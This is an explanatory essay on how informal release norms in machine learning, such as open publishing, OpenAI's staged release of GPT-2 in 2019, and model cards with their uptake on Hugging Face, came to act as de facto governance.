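# How informal release norms in machine learning became de facto governance

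## How machine learning shared its work before 2019

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve at a task by learning from data. A release norm is a shared expectation about how, when and to whom developers make a model, and the facts about it, available. Before 2019 the main expectation was that researchers would publish their papers, and preferably their code, for anyone to use. Between 2019 and 2026 developers added other norms: releasing some models in stages, publishing short documents on what a model could and could not do, keeping models behind controlled interfaces, writing licences that forbid certain uses, and reporting on abilities that might help somebody do serious harm. These norms shaped what developers did even though no law required them at first, which is what "de facto governance" means here. Governments later adopted parts of them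 in law and practice.

### What a researcher releases

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community and describes a typical project. Researchers train a model using familiar techniques with some change of their own, compare it with similar models on standard tasks, and write up the results. They then have up to four things to share.

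The paper describes the change and the results, usually in about eight pages. The code is the programs that ran the experiment, which Shevlane likens to a biologist's lab notebook. The data are the examples from which the model learned. Most projects use public datasets, and colleagues expect a team that builds its own to share that too. The trained model in practice means its weights, the numbers that training produces and that set the strength of the connections inside a neural network. BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, has more than 300 million of them. The model is stored on disk as these numbers and a short piece of code that defines how they fit together.

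Results are often hard to reproduce from a paper alone. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 study by Raff of attempts to reproduce 255 papers. The attempts succeeded 85% of the time when the original authors helped and 4% of the time when they did not reply. The gap probably overstates the effect of that help, since authors who trust their results may be more willing to give it. Having the code makes reproduction easier, but running it to train a large model can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars or more, so researchers came to expect the weights of large models as well.

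*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) puts these options on a scale that runs from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), to source code, a trained model and tutorials. The less a team shares, the more skill and computing power somebody else needs to recreate the same ability. Anyone who downloads a trained model's weights skips the training and, on a suitable computer, has a working tool.

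A laboratory cannot take back model weights once it has released them. It cannot take back a published paper either, but a reader of the paper still has to build something, while someone with the weights does not. Shevlane compares the case with Amazon's Kindle. Amazon once deleted copies of *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' devices, which it could do only because its own software ran on them. A laboratory has no such control over a file on a stranger's machine. It also cannot release only the harmless part of a model, because the same weights serve every use. For example, the same file may summarise both medical records and intercepted letters.

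### How openness became the default

Researchers deliberately built the habit of free sharing, starting with a fight over access to papers. Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, founded the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR) in 2000 to publish articles free on the web. The leading journal of the time, *Machine Learning*, belonged to the commercial publisher Kluwer. In 2001 forty members of its editorial board resigned, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In their resignation letter, which Michael Jordan (2001) circulated in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, they noted that a subscription cost $1,050 a year for an institution and $120 for an individual, and that authors received none of the money. JMLR quickly rose to first among 74 artificial intelligence journals in the citation rankings for 2002, according to the history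 on its website.

Researchers took longer to share code. In *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* (2007), Sonnenburg, Braun and fourteen colleagues complained that researchers did not openly share their implementations and that the software was worse as a result. They wanted better incentives. One of them, Fernando Pereira, recalled in a blog post, *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007), that he had argued at a 2006 workshop that resources follow recognition and citation, so software needed its own peer review and citations. JMLR opened a section for open-source software in 2007.

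By 2018, many machine learning researchers were willing to defend free access to papers. When the publisher Springer Nature announced a subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, researchers pledged not to submit to it, review for it or edit it. They saw "no role for closed access or author-fee publication" in the future of their field (quoted in Techdirt, 2018). About 3,000 people had signed by 15 May, according to a count from the magazine *Science* cited in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018).

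Researchers kept sharing their work because it helped their careers. They submitted short papers to big conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, often posted preprints (copies that need not have passed peer review) on a public server, and put their code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software. Shevlane found that job advertisements asked for first-author papers at named conferences, and that both universities and corporate laboratories considered publications when deciding promotions. Reviewers also liked to see a link to code. Pineau and colleagues, who ran the reproducibility programme at NeurIPS in 2019, found that papers with code at submission received higher scores, though stronger teams may have been more likely to have code ready.

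Companies mostly followed the same norms. Their laboratories published heavily and often left researchers free of product work. Shevlane offers several possible reasons, including prestige and the value of having in-house experts, but does not claim to know which mattered most. Exceptions included JFT-300M, an internal dataset of labelled images that Google researchers used in papers but the company did not release.

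"Openness by default" describes what researchers expected of one another better than what all of them did. Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, checked 400 papers from two long-running AI conferences, IJCAI and AAAI, against a list of what an independent team would need to repeat the work. No paper documented everything on the list, and only 6% came with code, a figure Gundersen repeats in a later essay for the OECD. Papers at the conferences closest to machine learning included code more often. Pineau and colleagues put the share at under 50% for NeurIPS 2018, 67% for ICML 2019 and 74.4% for NeurIPS 2019. Because the conferences have different habits, the 6% and the 74.4% do not show a trend.

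The shortfall in sharing had lasting effects. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) reports an attempt to replicate 30 highly cited AI studies. The team dropped eight because the data or hardware was impractical to obtain, and it fully or partly reproduced 11 of the remaining 22. Sharing less, for whatever reason, would have made an existing problem worse.

### Who may do what with knowledge

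A useful term for arrangements of this kind is "knowledge-control regimes", which Shevlane's thesis takes from the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner's 2017 book on the Human Genome Project. These are legal or informal arrangements that assign rights, duties and restrictions over a piece of knowledge. Under therapist-patient confidentiality, for example, the therapist may know what the patient said but has a duty not to repeat it, and a neighbour has no right to hear it. Other regimes exist to spread knowledge rather than restrict it.

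Shevlane identifies two arrangements for sharing work in AI research. Under the first, the conference system, authors share their ideas with the whole field and can demand a citation in return, but they cannot stop anybody from using the ideas. Under the second, which is informal, peers expect authors who write about software to publish that software. Both arrangements help scientists check and extend one another's results. Shevlane observes that neither specifically accounts for risks to society.

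The debate over code at NeurIPS supports his point. Pineau and colleagues list the objections they heard most often when the conference drew up its 2019 code policy, and none of them concerns malicious use of the code. The objections were that some authors had confidential data or proprietary software, that some experiments needed more computing power than any reviewer had, and that rerunning faulty code repeats its faults.

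Shevlane goes further and argues that openness shields researchers from responsibility. A laboratory that sells access to a model soon has to decide which customers and uses to accept, while one that posts the model for everyone never faces that decision and usually never learns who used the model or for what. His interviewees were not a random sample, and he thought that many of them were on the defensive, so the thesis is weaker evidence of what researchers in general believed. But the argument about responsibility does not depend much on their beliefs, because once someone downloads a model, the developer cannot monitor or stop its use, whatever the developer intended.

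### First doubts in 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* appeared in February 2018 and grew out of a workshop at Oxford a year earlier. Its 26 authors came from universities, policy institutes, security firms and OpenAI, then a non-profit research company in San Francisco. Brundage and colleagues accepted that the field's norms strongly favoured openness and that openness had real benefits, but asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing a result or withhold it for security reasons.

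They suggested mechanisms to investigate, without endorsing any of them. Researchers in sensitive areas could assess the risks of a result before publishing it. A provider could keep a system on its own computers and let customers send requests to it, under terms that forbid misuse and with limits on how fast requests can be sent, which make large-scale abuse harder. A team could also share a hazardous result only with organisations that met certain security standards. Their example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full was software that imitates a chosen person's voice, which a fraudster could use.

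The paper predicted that limits on code would not fully succeed, because compliance would be imperfect and a well-funded attacker could resort to espionage, though less capable attackers might be easier to hold off. It also warned companies against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. Some people at the workshop thought that concentrating AI services in a few organisations was the biggest danger. An appendix left open the question of how the community would adopt risk assessment "in the absence of regulation".

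Soon afterwards OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of the principles it meant to follow in pursuing its mission. The company wrote that it currently published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The passage is a forecast, with no threshold for withholding research and no named person or body to decide. According to Shevlane, though, no other prominent laboratory was making this argument publicly at the time.

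Three of the report's authors worked at OpenAI, which published the Charter, so the two documents are not independent signs of a change in the field. The idea had not spread far by October 2019, when the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), surveyed the many new sets of AI ethics guidelines and found only a few that allowed for limited release. She named three documents: the report, the Charter and a checklist from a European Union expert group. OpenAI's later statements took another direction. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the company's statement of April 2026, has no passage on whether OpenAI will publish its research.

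### The example of computer security

Brundage and colleagues borrowed much of their thinking from computer security, where researchers had already worked out when to withhold information. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the vendor privately, the two agree on a period for repairs, and the researcher publishes when the period ends. Researchers often demonstrate publicly that the flaw exists without releasing a finished attack. Many security experts criticized this custom because they held that open publication made vendors repair their products faster. The US government also intervened early on. After the Morris worm, a graduate student's self-copying program, disrupted the internet in 1988, the Defense Department reportedly urged researchers at Berkeley not to publish the code they had recovered, as Shevlane recounts.

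The comparison with software flaws helps only up to a point. A program's owner can repair a flaw, after which there is much less reason to keep it secret. A model that writes convincing fraudulent letters is working as designed, and no single vendor can make the people who receive them less vulnerable. Delay therefore helps only if someone uses the time, for instance to build tools that detect the letters. Brundage and colleagues imagined institutions that would hold back a result until safeguards existed while protecting the researchers' claim to have found it first, which matters in a field where careers depend on publications. Shevlane knew of no attempt before 2019 to reorganize the sharing of AI research around risk.

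### When a norm has hardened

A release norm has changed from a proposal or habit into a binding rule when (1) other developers follow it without being asked, (2) a developer who doesn't follow it has to explain why in public, and (3) a platform, buyer or government requires it. A norm can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Free access to papers had come close to meeting all three conditions by 2018. Researchers took it for granted, a publisher that departed from it faced a boycott, and JMLR required it for publication. Open code was further from meeting them. Most authors at NeurIPS 2019 supplied code, and a checklist asked them whether they had, but the conference's policy only "expects" it for accepted papers and does not require it. Holding a model back for fear of misuse met none of the conditions at the start of 2019. The practice was supported by a report and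 one sentence in a company charter, which OpenAI first acted on that February with a language model named GPT-2.

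## GPT-2 and staged release, 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text and can write whole pages by repeating that step. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI announced it on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). In one sample, GPT-2 was given two sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and continued the story with a biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. OpenAI estimated that about half of the model's attempts were reasonable on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit.

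OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months and published three smaller ones in the meantime. It later called this staged release.

### Why OpenAI held GPT-2 back

Shevlane interviewed members of OpenAI and gave them pseudonyms. One senior member, "Cameron", recalled people telling him not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. A month or two later, Cameron sat in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted samples for his colleagues without selecting the best, and the quality alarmed them.

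OpenAI had other motives besides preventing misuse. Cameron told Shevlane that withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing". He and his colleagues expected far more capable models within about five years and wanted the field to have practised caution by then. They also wanted to speak before Google released similar models, which they assumed it would do in the usual way. In January 2019 a blog post by Google researchers had described generating long, realistic articles as an exciting application of a related model design.

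These motives imply different tests of success. If GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, the fear of misuse would look exaggerated, but little would have been lost by rehearsing.

### February: the smallest version

OpenAI published a paper, code for generating text and the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. (OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later corrected them to 124, 355 and 774 million.)

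OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce and publish the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. The company promised to say more in six months but did not say whether or when it would publish the larger versions. MIT Technology Review later described the staged release as a revision OpenAI made to its stance in May. That description fits the February text better than OpenAI's later reference to its "original staged release plan" does.

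### May: a larger version, and partners

In May OpenAI released the version with 355 million parameters and defined staged release as "the gradual release of a family of models over time", with pauses to study the effects of each one. It judged this version riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model, and thought that many others could already train something similar. The factors it listed included how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would publish, signs of real-world use, demand for beneficial uses and the advice of experts. It set no thresholds for these, so nobody outside the company could tell what would have stopped the next release.

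To look for misuse, OpenAI sorted possible wrongdoers into three tiers: people with little skill and few resources; programmers able to build a malicious product, such as a spam tool; and skilled, well-funded groups, such as state-backed ones. Staff then monitored online forums where people plan disinformation and harassment. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but the participants seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by May.

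OpenAI also shared the two largest versions with outside researchers, and by August it had four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believe machine-written text, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested the model for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can still detect the model's output after someone has fine-tuned it (trained it further on a particular kind of text).

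OpenAI had to approve each project. Partners signed a non-commercial agreement that barred them from passing the model on or using it for anything else, used the model through a secure interface without receiving a copy, or did both. OpenAI later published the agreement for other organisations to reuse. There were only four partners. Cameron told Shevlane that in April a colleague had "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out how little research they had to base a decision on.

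### August: the first evidence

By the time OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version on 20 August, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet published a full-size model. OpenAI also had its first results from Cornell, where Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to judge news articles. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had generated the GPT-2 samples and chosen which to show, as a disinformation team might, so the 72% figure reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

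GPT-2's output looked difficult to detect. Detectors reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s, and fine-tuning the model made detection harder. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. The difference matters a lot when few articles are machine-written. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 of the 9,900 articles that people wrote, so about five of every six flagged articles are false positives. At 99.9%, it would catch nearly all of the machine-written articles and wrongly flag about ten others.

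OpenAI wrote that the studies of readers made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It released the 774-million-parameter version in the same announcement. It said the full model would follow in a few months unless misuse of the new version or a partner's findings changed the plan.

### November: the full model

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November with a model card, a short document on the model's uses and limits. Other developers had already published larger models, so withholding this one could no longer achieve much. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release.

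In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of text from three versions of GPT-2 out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said that the small final gain made it more inclined to release the full model. But the full model's gain over the 355-million version was 0.84, more than four times as large. A developer who compares each version only with the one before it can find every step acceptable even when the total increase is large.

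The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. OpenAI had built its own detector, which recognised about 95% of the full model's output, and published it even though this would also help people evade it. The detector was not good enough to use alone by the standard OpenAI had set in August, and OpenAI recommended combining it with human judgment and data about where a text came from.

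OpenAI had staged the release because it feared misuse, and it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That is some evidence against the fear that amateurs would flood the internet with fake text as soon as they could download a model, since amateurs tend to discuss such things publicly. It is much weaker evidence about the other risks. State-backed groups do not announce their plans on public forums, and a competent spammer would have produced text that, on OpenAI's own figures, neither readers nor software could reliably recognise. Also, only the weaker versions were public for most of the nine months.

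Even a complete record of misuse would not have shown whether staged release worked, because there would have been little misuse to find either if the delay had prevented harm or if GPT-2 had never been dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and it expected misuse to become more likely as models generated text more reliably.

### Other developers' choices

Withholding a model achieves little once somebody else publishes an equivalent, and many people could have published an equivalent of GPT-2 in 2019. Estimates of its training cost ranged from under $10,000, for somebody willing to wait more than a month, to $250,000. Shevlane and OpenAI describe what several developers did with comparable models.

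| Developer | When (2019) | What they published |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, a software company | May | Nothing larger than OpenAI had released |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI (GROVER) | May | Smaller models, training code and detectors; the largest model on request, and publicly in September |
| Connor Leahy, a student in Germany | June | Code, but not the full-size model |
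| AI21 Labs, an Israeli company | August | A 345-million version only |
| NVIDIA, a chip maker | August | Code for a model of 8.3 billion parameters, but not its weights |
| Two graduate students at Brown University | August | A full-size model |
| Salesforce, a software company (CTRL) | September | A model of 1.6 billion parameters |

Some of those who held back did not share OpenAI's fears. AI21 Labs thought the danger of fake news was overstated but followed OpenAI out of respect for colleagues who had considered the matter. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2. According to Cameron, NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity.

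Researchers built GROVER in about two months to write fake news, so that they could learn to detect it. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, thought that withholding such models from researchers was more dangerous than sharing them, and he gave the largest version to people who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google. He thought the norm against posting such models publicly was mistaken, but he told Shevlane that he followed it at first because posting the model might "rub people the wrong way".

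Leahy came closest to breaking the staged release on his own. He spent a couple of hundred hours on his replication, using about $43,000 worth of computing time that Google gave him. His technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, describes about a week of training on hardware more powerful than OpenAI's. He then announced that he would publish the model unless somebody changed his mind. The next day, Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, talked him through possible misuses, but Leahy still leaned towards release.

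Buck, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, persuaded Leahy. He argued that GPT-2 itself probably would not do much harm, but that laboratories with more dangerous systems would later need to feel free to take their time, and publishing now would weaken that habit. Leahy did not want to become famous for refusing to cooperate.

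Leahy's model was poor. In *Addendum*, a follow-up post, he compared the two models' perplexity, which measures roughly how many candidates a model has left for each next word (lower is better). On one standard test GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model 109.47. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had published. He still withheld it, partly because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because releasing it would contradict his own argument. The episode therefore shows that a norm could sway a determined outsider, but not that it kept a dangerous model out of circulation.

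The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their model on 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release. It was slightly weaker than the full GPT-2 on most tests and stronger than the 774-million version. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that if two master's students with no experience of language modelling could do this for about $50,000 of computing, many others could too. They had adapted GROVER's code, so that model's partial release made their full release easier. They had also tried several times to reach GPT-2's authors about technical details and got no answer. Leahy, by contrast, announced his plan, emailed OpenAI and had a call with its staff within a day.

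Salesforce followed in September with CTRL, which let users choose the style of the output, such as that of a Reddit forum on conspiracy theories. Some researchers had thought GPT-2 harmless because it was hard to steer, and CTRL weakened that argument.

Google's cloud business supplied computing for GROVER, CTRL and both student replications. Gokaslan thought it had a commercial reason, because such models were then much easier to train on Google's own chips than on NVIDIA's, and people who built on the published code would probably keep using Google's. He told Shevlane that the Google team had asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. Google's researchers withheld the weights of their own chatbot in January 2020, citing safety and bias. Shevlane thinks companies could follow the norm more easily than universities because company managers can block a publication.

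Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that it took 4 to 7 months before a malicious person could download a model similar to the full GPT-2. The norm had also begun to strengthen, although no platform, buyer or government required it. Several developers followed it without being asked, and Salesforce, which did not, published a long justification.

### Objections and replies

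The day after the announcement, fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) on its website. The post made the case for releasing the model because few people had yet done so thoughtfully, but it left open whether OpenAI should have released GPT-2. It was more careful than much of the reaction on social media.

Many researchers suspected OpenAI of hype. It had briefed journalists before other scientists could examine the model, and during 2019 it was raising capital and moving away from its non-profit form. One critic joked that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a test of word prediction by 0.8 points and was "dangerous now". Perplexity on that test did fall by only that much, from 18.3 to 17.48, but on another test, LAMBADA, it fell from 99 to 8.6. OpenAI's policy staff replied that the public and governments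 had to hear about the risk because AI researchers could not address it alone. Neither side could prove its point about motives, because OpenAI might have talked to the press either to get attention or to give a sincere warning.

A more practical complaint was that OpenAI had withheld the model from the people best able to study it. Researchers normally learn what a model can do by having many people try it. One doctoral student who made this case to Shevlane also acknowledged that once everyone has found out that a model is dangerous, "it's too late". An OpenAI policy researcher whom Shevlane calls Robin answered that AI researchers could help detect synthetic text, but that disinformation experts understood far better how somebody might use it to topple a government.

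OpenAI's partnerships did little to meet the complaint. This weakened the scheme on its own terms, because refusing access to people who could build their own copies gave them a reason to do so. According to Zellers, OpenAI offered his group only a demonstration of a smaller version, with no control over how it generated text, and the group then built GROVER. The Brown students had also started out wanting to study GPT-2.

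Others argued that delay was pointless because the method was public, and that open models would help defenders most. GROVER, for example, could be adapted to recognise its own output. But a detector protects readers only if platforms run it and it makes few mistakes, and OpenAI's accuracy figures were discouraging. OpenAI had claimed only that it could gain time, not that it could prevent replication. The main results of the delay were a few studies and some imperfect detectors.

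Training a large model is expensive, but adapting one is cheap (fine-tuning BERT for a particular task cost about $3). Robin also argued that, because of this difference, a developer who posts the weights gives up its only chance to influence what happens next. The Salesforce team drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures, arguing that the developer should not be the focus of governance because other people would adapt the model after its release.

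### Partnership on AI and the search for a general rule

OpenAI wanted the rest of the field to take up the question, and it turned to Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups. In March 2019 the two held a dinner for researchers and managers. The guests disagreed about whether company laboratories should check papers for malicious uses before publication. One guest, who had recently designed the review process at a large laboratory, left intending to look into adding such a check. By the summer OpenAI and Partnership on AI had begun a joint project on publication norms.

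The project listed questions for researchers to ask themselves before publishing, including why they might regret it a year later and how their work might have changed society in 20 years.

CTRL was an early trial of outside review. Salesforce wrote that instead of governing itself it had sought review from experts at Partnership on AI, who drew on values "from across society". Shevlane found that the review had involved only Partnership on AI's staff, not its member groups. The staff supplied questions, which Salesforce answered in private. Partnership on AI received a summary of the conclusions and did not recommend release. Its staff had to sign confidentiality agreements, and Salesforce declined to show Shevlane the answers. OpenAI had at least published its evidence, so others could dispute it.

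In 2021 the project recommended that researchers discuss possible harms in their papers and that conferences consider those harms in peer review. This rule was much more general than staged release, and easier to follow because it called for no delay.

### How "staged release" changed its meaning

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each a different model that it could not recall once it was public. In 2020 it began offering GPT-3 through an interface while keeping the weights, which let it widen or narrow access to a single model. Robin described this to Shevlane as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2".

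OpenAI still used the older kind of staging for some models, including CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with captions. Outsiders soon used CLIP to steer image generators, a use OpenAI's staff had not had in mind. Pausing after a small release can reveal such uses, which are harder to foresee in the laboratory.

As developers came to host their most capable models, "staged release" increasingly meant giving access first to a few testers, then to approved customers, then to everybody, perhaps with fine-tuning disabled at the start. The limited releases of 2026 are staged in this sense. A developer can now correct a mistake by closing an account or withdrawing the model, but outsiders cannot examine the weights at any stage. The term has also become vaguer. In 2019 it referred to four models of stated sizes, with a public report at each step after the first, whereas a company can now use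 it for almost any launch that does not reach all its customers at once.

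## Model cards, from a research paper to official forms

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it attached a model card, a format that nine researchers, eight of them at Google, had presented at a conference that January. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should publish a one- to two-page record with it, covering what the model is for, how well it works and for whom it works badly. Unlike staged release, this required no delay, because a developer could write the card and post the weights on the same day.

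The proposal responded to failures in commercial products. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. People discovered faults like these only after companies had deployed the systems, because the documentation, if there was any, gave buyers little information about performance.

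Mitchell and colleagues pointed to industries that had already dealt with this problem. Electronics makers publish datasheets showing how each component performs under different conditions. In medicine, drug trials with only male participants had led to overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring trial results to be reported separately by age, race and gender.

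### The nine sections of a card

Mitchell and colleagues divided the card into nine sections and filled in two examples. One was for a smile detector they had trained on CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs.

| Section | What the developer writes | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1 |
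| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses to avoid | Cartoon smiles, finding smiling photos; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect accuracy | Gender and age tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting relevant but untested |
| Metrics | The chosen measures of error, and the reasons for choosing them | Four error rates, including false positives and false negatives |
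| Evaluation data | The test data, and why the developer chose them | CelebA's test pictures |
| Training data | The same detail if possible, otherwise at least the mix of groups | CelebA's training pictures |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for combinations of factors | Error rates by gender, by age and by both |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them | The faces belong to public figures |
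| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as untested groups | No data on race or skin type; only two genders |

Under "Factors", the developer lists everything that might plausibly affect the model's accuracy, says which of these the tests covered, and explains any omissions. The smile detector's card lists skin type as relevant but has no results for it, because CelebA has no labels for skin type.

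The choice of metrics matters because a model can make several kinds of error. A company that runs surveillance cameras may worry most about people its system misses, while the people on camera worry about false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommended that developers list all the main error rates and say which they had prioritized.

Mitchell and colleagues also let companies keep a lot secret. A developer did not have to reveal proprietary training methods and could describe confidential data in outline. They expected a developer to publish the card after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks, but they set no minimum score that a model had to reach.

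### How a good average hides a bad result

The central idea of "Model Cards for Model Reporting" was that developers should report performance separately for different groups, and for combinations of groups. Suppose, for example, that an airport tests a program that compares travellers' faces with their passport photographs. All 1,000 people in the test are carrying their own passports, so every rejection is an error. The program accepts 950 of them, and its maker advertises an accuracy of 95%.

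| Travellers | Number tested | Wrongly rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| Men | 550 | 23 | 95.8% |
| Women | 450 | 27 | 94% |
| Under 60 | 700 | 30 | 95.7% |
| 60 and over | 300 | 20 | 93.3% |
| Men under 60 | 300 | 18 | 94% |
| Women under 60 | 400 | 12 | 97% |
| Men 60 and over | 250 | 5 | 98% |
| Women 60 and over | 50 | 15 | 70% |

Accuracy differs by less than two points between men and women and by less than three between the age groups. Someone who checked gender and age separately would probably approve the program. But it turns away 30% of older women, who make up only 5% of the test and so barely affect the average.

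With only fifty people, a standard 95% confidence interval for that 30% runs from about 19% to 44%. Even 19% is three times the error rate of any other combination in the table. Mitchell and colleagues asked for confidence intervals because each result becomes less certain as a developer divides the test data more finely.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" took the idea of combining categories such as race and gender from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who had written about a lawsuit against General Motors that failed in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked in its factories.

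One of the two example cards showed that when the smile detector labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for any other group. The other card covered Perspective, a tool that scores how toxic an online comment is. Its first version performed badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already found, and its fifth version treated them much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues thought teams might find such faults earlier if they wrote a card for every launch.

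This part of the card also takes the most work to complete, because a developer needs test data with labels for the relevant groups, and such data were rare in 2019. Labelling people by race or gender is contentious, and Mitchell and colleagues recommended using either labels that people had chosen for themselves or labels clearly marked as someone else's perception.

### From Google to Hugging Face

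The card competed with "fact sheets", proposed by IBM, and "explainability fact sheets", proposed by researchers at the University of Bristol. Both describe a whole AI system instead of the model inside it. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) attributes the card's popularity to Hugging Face, which runs a leading website for sharing models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces the card's adoption to its inventors' move from Google to Hugging Face.

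Each model on Hugging Face has its own page, and the card is a text file on that page. The card starts with a block of basic facts that software can read, followed by the headings of Hugging Face's template. Hugging Face thus made the card the normal place to describe a model, but it doesn't require developers to fill in the sections on bias, risks and limitations.

The format also changed as it spread. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) lists the conventional sections of a Hugging Face card: training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and how to start. The last is for readers who want to run the model right away. There is no separate section for factors.

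Software defaults visibly affected what developers disclosed. Of the 639 cards in the study with a section on environmental impact, 542 appeared to have got the section from model-building software that automatically fills in the carbon emissions figure.

### How full the cards are

Liang and colleagues counted 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then searched the cards for keywords typical of each section and found a training section in 74.3%, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. The share with a limitations section was falling.

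Liang and colleagues found performance figures in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. Automatic searches like theirs miss some figures, so the true share may be somewhat higher. Most of the figures they found were averages over a whole test set, the practice Mitchell and colleagues had wanted to end.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on the site as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a card, and 376 (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety. The difference between 99.6% and the earlier study's 42.8% doesn't show a trend, because the earlier study included every hobbyist's upload and this one covered only the most popular models.

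I would not read much reassurance into the 75.2% either.

Chae and colleagues measured safety content by searching for keywords. They found that safety sections often consist of general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing how the developer tested the model or when it failed.

Among the 500 models, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a model's card contained. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google had many such keywords, while cards for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had few.

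Liang and colleagues had found that the 100 most popular models had much fuller cards than the rest, with a limitations section in 39% and an evaluation section in 47%. The two findings are compatible because Liang and colleagues compared popular models with everything on the site, including abandoned experiments, while Chae and colleagues compared popular models with one another. A model with many users will almost certainly have a card, but among popular models, those with more users do not have fuller cards.

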